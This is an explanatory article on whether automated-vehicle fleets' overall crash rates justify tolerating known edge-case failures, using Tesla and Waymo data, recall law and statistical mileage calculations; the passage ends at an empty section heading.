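# Fleet-level crash statistics as justification for accepting known edge-case failures

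## What is the argument from a fleet's crash rate?

Companies that run automated cars use the argument from a fleet's crash rate when someone points to a particular mistake their cars keep making. They argue that the cars should stay on the road because, over all the miles they have driven, they crash less often than human drivers do. Tesla has argued this way about Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, since 2016, when someone first died in a car using it. Tesla said this was the first death in more than 130 million miles on Autopilot, while across all vehicles in the United States someone died every 94 million miles (Fortune, 2016). A rate based on a single death could easily be several times too high or too low. By the end of 2023, Tesla was citing billions of miles.

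Whether the argument works depends on a handful of terms that news coverage tends to blur, starting with who is driving.

### Supervised and driverless cars

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, following a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopts the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At Level 2, called supervised driving here, the software can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and Tesla insists in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) that the driver is in control at all times. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within certain limits, and anyone in the car is a passenger. Waymo, a robotaxi company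 owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel.

A crash rate from supervised driving measures the software and the human driver together. If drivers catch nine out of ten software mistakes, only the tenth can cause a crash, so the rate can be low even when the software errs often. When the car has no driver to catch mistakes, the rate comes much closer to measuring the software alone.

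A Level 4 system's operating domain (engineers write "operational design domain") is the set of places, times and conditions in which it may drive. A fleet's record covers only that domain. Supervised systems also have intended limits, though a manufacturer may leave it to the driver to respect them. Tesla first posted its 2024 text in December 2023, in reply to a Washington Post investigation of this issue. The newspaper had found at least eight crashes between 2016 and 2023 in which drivers could switch Autopilot on in situations Tesla had not designed it for, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla says it is 'morally obligated' to continue improving Autopilot*.

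### Crash rates and benchmarks

A fleet-level crash rate is the number of crashes of a given severity divided by all the miles the fleet has driven. For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla counted one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in use, or about 0.21 crashes per million miles. That rate is hard to interpret without a human-driver benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers under comparable conditions.

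Tesla compared Autopilot's crash rate with two benchmarks. Its own customers, driving without Autopilot, had one crash every 1.40 million miles (0.71 per million), and the United States as a whole had one about every 652,000 miles (1.53 per million). Autopilot's rate was 3.5 times better than the first and 7.4 times better than the second, so the choice of benchmark alone doubles the advantage. The "comparable conditions" in the definition are hard to establish. A national average includes old cars and every kind of road, so a taxi fleet that works in a few cities needs a benchmark based on crashes of the same severity in those cities.

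### Known failures and what sets them off

A known edge-case failure is a wrong behaviour that the developer knows about and that can recur in an uncommon situation. The triggering condition is the feature of the situation that sets off the failure.

The standard example is the crash of May 2016, in which a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway hit a tractor trailer that was crossing the road. NHTSA found that the day was clear and the road dry, that the automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor braked, and that the driver took no action either. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, and it called the circumstances "extremely rare" in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The first self-driving car death may have just happened*. The white trailer is the triggering condition, and how rare it is depends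 on how specifically it is described. Trucks cross highways every day, but a trailer of that height and colour rarely crosses at that angle under that kind of sky.

Waymo described a more recent failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways a total of six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both.

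Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with human drivers. Every car in such a fleet runs much the same software, so Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. A known failure therefore differs from an ordinary accident. When one person misreads a row of cones, other drivers are no more likely to do so the next day, but the software will probably repeat the mistake wherever the triggering condition occurs.

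### Recalls that consist of software

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and correct it. This is legally a recall, even when no car goes back to a garage. The test for a safety defect depends on risk, since the statute defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, as NHTSA explains in a booklet on defects. Bryant Walker Smith's *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024) argues that a company conducts a recall when it updates its software to fix a safety problem, though some commentators have objected that a download is not a recall. Smith adds that an easy fix does not make the underlying problem any less serious. Smith calls these updates "virtual recalls" and grants that they have a large advantage, since nearly every affected car gets the repair.

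A software recall can be complete before the public hears of it. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing its fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. It filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December.

Smith adds that a company has no duty to recall cars merely to make a reasonably safe system safer. A company that can use a good average crash rate to present its fleet as safe therefore has a motive to describe the fix for a particular failure as an improvement rather than the repair of a defect.

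### Where the American data come from

Much of what outsiders know about these crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA issued the current version in April 2025, and it took effect that June and runs until April 2028. It applies to about a hundred named manufacturers and operators.

These companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. Crashes of these systems that cause lesser property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or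 was the only vehicle involved. A crash requires a physical impact, but a car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order yields crash counts but not rates, because companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for any measure of exposure. It also cautions that makers of supervised systems may never learn of some crashes, because the cars are privately owned and some models transmit little data. A company with good telemetry can therefore look worse than a competitor because it detects and reports more of its crashes.

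The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has asked for standardised mileage reporting. NHTSA declined in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it said that its crash-reporting order was an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and was not designed to compare technologies. It said it would keep the order in its present form while planning to turn it into a regulation. It also declined to require reports of near misses. Anyone who wants to calculate a fleet's crash rate must therefore get the mileage from another source, usually the company whose safety is in question.

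### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The fleet's overall crash rate is below the human-driver benchmark.
2. That rate already includes the known failure.
3. Stopping or restricting the fleet would put people back into human-driven cars, which are more dangerous.
4. Therefore it is acceptable to go on running the fleet with the failure in it.

Tesla stated nearly all of this argument in March 2018, a week after a Model X on Autopilot hit a concrete highway divider in California and killed its driver. CleanTechnica reprinted the statement in *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018). Tesla reported one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware, compared with one per 86 million for all American vehicles, a ratio of 3.7. It conceded that Autopilot does not prevent every accident, but warned that if people avoided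 it because they mistakenly believed it was less safe, the consequences would be "extremely severe". The 2024 text concludes that withholding such systems from more customers would be "morally indefensible".

The evidence for Premise 1 depends on the number of miles driven and the fairness of the benchmark, and the premise can be true of one company and unproven for another. Even the 2018 ratio needs careful interpretation, because it describes cars equipped with Autopilot hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on.

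Premise 2 is partly right. If a failure has been present all along and has caused crashes, the total already includes those crashes, and a critic who adds them to the fleet's rate counts them twice. But the premise is true only of failures that have already led to crashes. A car that drives into a construction zone and hits nobody adds to the fleet's miles but not to its crashes. Waymo listed no collision in its report on the freeway failure and said explicitly that the school-bus failure had caused none, so the crash rate counts these failures as zero crashes. According to Waymo, the school-bus behaviour appeared only with a software release of August 2025, so miles driven before that release provide no evidence about it. The past rate also doesn't account for changes in exposure, such as the fleet moving into a city with far more roadworks.

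Premise 3 is a claim about what people would do instead, and the answer differs for supervised and driverless cars. Someone who loses Autopilot would drive the same Tesla by hand, so the relevant comparison is with Teslas driven without Autopilot, and the 7.4-fold advantage over the American average is irrelevant. Someone who loses a robotaxi might drive, hail a human driver, take the bus or stay at home. In its 2018 statement, Tesla went well beyond these cases by estimating that its safety level, applied to the world's 1.25 million annual road deaths, would save about 900,000 lives a year. The figure follows from the ratio (1.25 million less 1.25 million divided by 3.7 is about 910,000), but only if an advantage over the average American vehicle would hold worldwide.

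Premise 3 also treats restricting a fleet as the same thing as stopping it. A Waymo car barred from the freeway can often take surface streets instead, so the passenger does not have to go back to a human driver.

If all three premises are true, fewer people get hurt with the fleet running than without it. Companies that conclude from this that the known failures are acceptable are also assuming, usually without saying so, that only the total number of people hurt matters, regardless of who they are or how easily the company could have prevented their injuries.

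### Three conclusions under one word

"Acceptable" can mean that the fleet may keep operating, that it may keep operating in the situation where it fails, or that the company does not have to fix the failure. People on both sides switch between these meanings, but each claim needs its own evidence.

The fleet-level crash rate is the right kind of evidence for the claim that the fleet may keep operating. It has to be based on enough miles, compared with a fair benchmark, and accompanied by some account of how people would travel if the service stopped.

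A fleet's overall crash rate covers all its miles, so it can't establish whether the fleet should be allowed to keep operating in the small fraction of them where it fails. That decision requires a situation-specific rate, which is the number of failures in one kind of situation divided by the number of times the system meets that situation, compared with the same rate for human drivers. The drawbacks of avoiding the situation also matter. If avoiding it for a few weeks would only make trips slower, even a modest excess risk is hard to defend.

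A good average crash rate barely supports the claim that a known failure needs no fix. Repairing the software sends nobody back to a human-driven car, so premise 3 is irrelevant except during the time the repair takes. To defend leaving a failure alone, a company would need evidence about the repair itself, for example that it would introduce new faults. That does happen, and Smith mentions the Boeing 737 MAX, where software meant to solve a hardware problem created new problems.

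Waymo responded differently to its freeway and school-bus failures. After the freeway events of 18 May 2026, it restricted freeway driving but not the rest of its service. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to the freeways on 25 June. In the school-bus case, it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries and filed a recall, but refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). As early as 2014, Smith foresaw that a company able to change its software overnight would have to choose quickly between switching a defective feature off, running it in a reduced mode, and leaving it on until the correction was ready.

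Tesla's 2018 statement is harder to classify. It used the fleet's average to address a doubt about Autopilot in general, but the driver's brother had raised a narrower one. He said the car had repeatedly behaved erratically at the junction where the crash took place, and that Tesla's service staff found nothing wrong when the driver brought it in. If his account is right, the fleet's average did not address the family's concern.

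Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots, can make the same kind of argument. The average they use is the harmlessness rate, the share of a model's answers to a given set of requests that human or automated graders judge not harmful. A developer might cite a high rate to justify deploying a model that it knows will in rare cases give a severely harmful answer.

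## How many miles does it take to show that a fleet is safe?

The claim that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers is hardest to prove for fatal crashes, because human drivers have so few of them per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with twice that death rate would still have about an even chance of driving its first 30 million miles without killing anyone.

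The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, with test driving as the only evidence. At the time, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

### Miles without a death

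Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance that the mile passes without one. If F never changes and no mile affects another, the chance of driving n miles in a row without a death is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that a fleet is at least as reliable as R, a tester needs a run so long that a fleet with reliability R would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

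n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996. For the human death rate, ln(R) is −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

95% confidence means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The probability that the fleet is safer than human drivers is a different figure, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the miles were driven. The 95% level is a convention. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles here, while 99% would raise it to 423 million.

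Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − F) is about −F when F is small, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/F. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, uses it in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* to estimate that showing a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The rule also gives the upper confidence bound after n miles without a failure. The highest failure rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

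### Miles with deaths in them

A large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and the upper bound on its death rate must then account for it. Deaths follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of deaths is m, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), and at most two is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2). Setting each expression to 0.05, solving for m, and dividing by the human death rate per mile gives the distance a fleet must drive before its upper bound falls to the human rate.

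| Deaths so far | Value of m | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

So the first death adds about 160 million miles to the requirement, and each of the next two adds a little less.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's death rate to a given precision. If a fleet has x deaths in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. The count has a standard deviation of about √x, so a 95% confidence interval runs from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x, and the relative error is 1.96/√x. For an error no larger than δ, the fleet needs

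x = (1.96/δ)²

deaths. A precision of 20% therefore takes 96 deaths, and at the human rate a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before it had that many.

Their third calculation tests whether a fleet is better than human drivers. Call the human rate H and the fleet's true rate λ. The upper end of the fleet's confidence interval, which is about λ + 1.645√(λ/n), has to fall below H. (The multiplier drops from 1.96 to 1.645 because only the upper end matters.) Solving for n gives

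n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

If the fleet is 20% safer than people, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. That is still too few for a reliable test, because the upper end of the confidence interval would on average equal the human rate, and a fleet that really is 20% safer would fail about half the time. Statisticians call the chance of passing when the improvement is real the power of the test. Raising it from 50% to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance needed to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the imaginary 100 cars.

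Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
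| Rate 20% below human drivers', at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Some engineers concluded that testers should count crashes rather than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which keep many crashes from becoming deadly. On that view, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show within a year that a fleet is safe. But counting crashes works only if about the same share of crashes are deadly for driverless cars as for human drivers. A driverless car may very rarely fail to see a trailer across the road but kill someone when it does, and such failures would hardly change its crash rate.

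### A much safer fleet needs fewer miles

The figure of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet that is only slightly better than people. The gap between the two rates, H − λ, is squared in the denominator, so the required mileage falls quickly as the improvement grows. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 5% safer than people would need 215 billion miles. For a fleet 90% safer, the same formula gives 70 million miles.

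That last number can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles. In 70 million miles, human drivers would average 0.76 deaths and the safer fleet 0.08. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of causing no deaths, so a record without deaths would be weak evidence of safety. The formula fails here because it approximates the distribution of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected.

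The exact Poisson calculation gives a more believable answer. A fleet 90% safer than human drivers has a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and so of passing the test. At 435 million miles, where the test allows one death, the chance of passing rises to 92%. A very safe fleet therefore needs about 400 million miles, a small fraction of 11 billion. The same reasoning explains why Waymo, which reports 70 to 90% fewer crashes that cause injuries or set off air bags, can reach statistical significance for those outcomes with the miles it already has.

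### Waymo's miles and its fatal crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) in five metropolitan areas. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the upper confidence bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above RAND's rate for human drivers.

At least two people had died by then. On 19 January 2025, a speeding SUV hit a line of cars stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo with another car behind it. The pileup killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Shaban, writing for NBC Bay Area, reported that it was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that the Waymo was not being blamed.

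The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner and the rider fell into the road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* adds that the collision threw the rider into the path of another car and the rider died in hospital.

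A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off, and Waymo's total does not include miles driven in Dallas. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. None of the three crashes began with a Waymo hitting someone.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is lower than the human rate. But the upper bound on that rate is 2.3, so the fleet could be twice as deadly as human drivers or several times safer. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

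Excluding both deaths because the Waymo cars did not cause them would mean excluding similar deaths from the human rate, since people also die in crashes where someone else hits a stopped or slowing car. The human rate would then fall below 1.09, and 271 million miles would be too few to show that Waymo's rate is lower. But counting both deaths in full is somewhat harsh on Waymo. National statistics count a death in a six-car pileup once, against the miles of all the vehicles on the road, whereas this calculation assigns the whole death to the one Waymo among the six.

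Waymo's total was 170 million miles in December 2025, so the fleet has since added about 17 million a month. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027, though that target would rise if anyone else died in a crash with one of its cars.

That is a long way from RAND's centuries, which is why the software engineer Derek Jones has called the 400-year figure "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that RAND had asked a different question. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how to justify putting large numbers of self-driving cars on the road, while Jones was asking whether cars already on the road had proved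 safe. Strigini drew a comparison with aviation, where accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether it will be safe.

I think Strigini is right about what the calculation was for, and the distinction matters for the argument from a fleet's crash rate. A company can collect hundreds of millions of miles only by exposing the public to the risk it is trying to measure. (A later RAND report nonetheless recommended early deployment, on the ground that waiting also costs lives.)

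### Do all the miles describe one system?

Every formula so far assumes a constant chance of failure per mile. Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), objects that each software update, perhaps one a week, and each change in where and how the cars drive could invalidate the experience gathered before it.

Waymo pools all its rider-only miles across software and hardware versions. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. These are good reasons if the aim is to learn how the fleet has done so far. Waymo treats the safety of a new version as a separate question, which it tries to settle with other tests before release.

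Suppose a release stays on the road for one month and covers 17 million miles without a death. Those miles alone put the upper bound at about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. Miles driven under earlier releases should count for something, because a new release keeps most of the old one's code and hardware, but there is no formula for how much. Waymo's cars had already driven well over 100 million miles when the release that caused the school-bus failure went out.

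A company could try to extrapolate from the trend instead. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements (moments when control passed to the human test driver). Their best estimate was an even chance of another disengagement within about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommended the method for planning tests but warned against using it to judge safety. Even after a model has forecast well for years, one update can make the cars much more dangerous, and the forecasts won't reflect the change until the next failure.

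The miles are also not fully independent. Clustered failures, like Waymo's seven freeway incidents on one day in May 2026, make the true uncertainty larger than the Poisson formulas give.

The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose above 1.3 by 2021. To show that it is safer than a human rate of 1.3, a fleet needs to drive about 230 million miles without a death. Driving 271 million miles without a death would therefore show that a fleet is safer than the drivers of 2021, but would fall just short of showing that it is safer than those of 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, and they acknowledged that this made their mileages too low.

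### Evidence from before the cars reach the road

Reliability engineers knew about this problem long before there were automated cars. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Strigini published an analysis that used commercial aviation as its example, with a target accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that directly takes 3 billion hours without an accident, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Strigini recalls that they concluded flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued the same year that nobody could test life-critical software long enough to measure its reliability. The human death rate on the road is a much easier target. At 25 miles per hour, it is about 270 deaths per billion hours, so a large fleet might drive enough to show that it meets that target.

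Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a probability that the system is safe, called the prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Strigini considers this more realistic than RAND's method, because anyone who builds a car takes precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand. But an assessor who has to write down a complete prior will include assumptions that nobody can justify, and when there are few or no failures to correct them, those assumptions can determine the result.

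Zhao and colleagues tried to remove that danger with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the cars. If there have been no deaths, that prior puts the remaining 10% probability on a death rate just above the human one, because a fleet with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

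The number of miles without a death needed to reach 95% confidence depends on the assessor's starting confidence, and is easiest to work out using odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts there needs no miles. One who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, needs the odds to improve by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. Starting at 50% takes 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure. Starting at 10%, or 1 to 9, requires a 171-fold improvement, which takes 476 million miles.

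So with the Bayesian method, much of the evidence for safety must come from whatever supports the prior rather than from road testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that this evidence could come from simulation and from the history of similar systems. They put most weight on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These don't rely on machine learning, so engineers can check them by conventional methods. The 2019 paper says that finding evidence strong enough for the reliability people now want from automated cars is an unsolved problem.

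Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths in familiar kinds of crashes, but a weaker reason for confidence about mistakes that people seldom make, since few human crashes involve them.

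The saving in miles also disappears once someone dies. With the same 90% starting confidence, the 2019 formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, compared with 435 million by the classical method. After two deaths, it requires about 3 billion. The requirement rises so much because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, which is very hard to reconcile with even one death. An assessor who started with a more modest claim, spread over more possibilities, would get a less extreme answer, but would also have saved fewer miles if no one had died.

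Later work deals with software updates. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after an update as separate unknowns and let the assessor state how they believe the two are related, for instance that the new version is probably no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further extensions, including one by Peter Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. A company using it would start with a small deployment, for which even a pessimistic forecast implies little harm, and expand as safe driving improved the forecast. That partly answers the worry about exposing the public to an unmeasured risk, because only a few cars are on the road while the uncertainty is greatest.

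### Counting encounters

The same formula applies to the failure rate in a specific situation, with encounters in place of miles. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a tester would need ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000, encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, the tester would need about 4,700 encounters.

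The number of miles needed to observe 3,000 encounters depends on how often the situation comes up. If a fleet meets a certain kind of construction zone once every million miles, 271 million miles contain about 271 encounters. Even if every one of them went well, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 90. Reaching 3,000 encounters would take 3 billion miles.

Fixing a known failure makes the shortage worse, because only encounters handled by the new software show directly whether the fix works. At 17 million miles a month, the fleet would meet this construction zone 17 times in the first month. Even if the software succeeded all 17 times, its failure rate could still be as high as 16%. Collecting 3,000 encounters would take nearly 15 years.

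Prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed here. For a target of 1 failure in 1,000, Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who is already 90% confident of a rate ten times lower needs fewer than 1,000 trials. But a company that has just discovered a failure has learned that its earlier confidence about that situation was misplaced, so it would need new evidence before starting from 90% again.

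A company can gather that evidence without waiting for rare situations to occur in traffic, by staging them on a test track or in simulation. Any company that can run a robotaxi service can stage 3,000 encounters. These must vary as real ones do, in light, layout, weather and the behaviour of other drivers, because running the same simulated construction zone 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

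## What do Waymo's comparisons with human drivers show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271.3 million miles and been in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 such crashes over the same miles. It therefore reported 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, along with 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the update in September, and Waymo had published nothing newer by late November.

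The 183 is a count of real crashes, but the 1,024 is an estimate, and most of the disagreement is about how to calculate it.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must file under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and sorts the crashes by outcome. In an injury crash, someone was reportedly hurt, whether in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. In an airbag crash, an airbag went off in any vehicle involved. In a serious-injury crash, someone died or had what police recorded as an incapacitating injury. Waymo's release notes (2025) explain that it requests the police reports for these crashes because the human figures also depend on how police rate injuries.

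Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashed after 100 miles would have the same crash rate as each of them. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

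Crash rates also vary within a city and tend to be higher in dense districts. Waymo therefore weights each district's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there. This weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the reduction is 73% instead of 82%.

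Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries. If some of those also go unreported, the human rates are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

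Minor crashes are harder to compare. Companies have had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo used to publish a comparison that included all property damage, but called its human benchmark the least trustworthy one available. It dropped the comparison in 2025, after NHTSA changed its rules so that companies must report some kinds of minor crash more often than others.

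Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Fault is a legal question that crash reports often do not settle, and the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Waymo's count would also include crashes in which a robotaxi braked so oddly that another driver ran into it, which a count of at-fault crashes could miss. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo's behaviour may have contributed, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that were not touched.

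### Results by city

Multiplying Waymo's miles in each area by the human rate of serious-injury crashes gives the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Serious-injury crashes: expected of humans | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 10 | 1 |
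| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction in injury crashes, partly because Waymo's rate is highest there.

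Waymo (2026) included Atlanta for the first time in its June update. Its website reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes there, but this means very little so far, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving the same 8.6 million miles without such a crash.

### How much three serious crashes can show

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes depends on only three events. If crashes follow the Poisson distribution, the usual 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At an average of 8.77, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

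e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, where m = 8.77

Three or more crashes would also happen 2.5% of the time if the average were 0.62. Dividing both limits by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives 1% and 15%, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact.

The previous update, with data through March 2026, gave similar results. Waymo had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, a 94% reduction, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 observed. The same calculation gives a range of 82% to 99% for the reduction. Over the next three months, human drivers would have had about eight more such crashes, while Waymo's count stayed at three.

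The benchmark isn't exact, but only a large error in it would change the conclusion. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be at least 70% at the same confidence. The count of three could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown rather than serious when it can't get a police report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with a range of 77% to 96%.

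The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, in which other road users ran into a Waymo, are probably two of the three events. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that serious harm around these cars is rare, but three crashes are far too few to show what kinds of serious mistakes the software makes.

### Which crashes Waymo avoids

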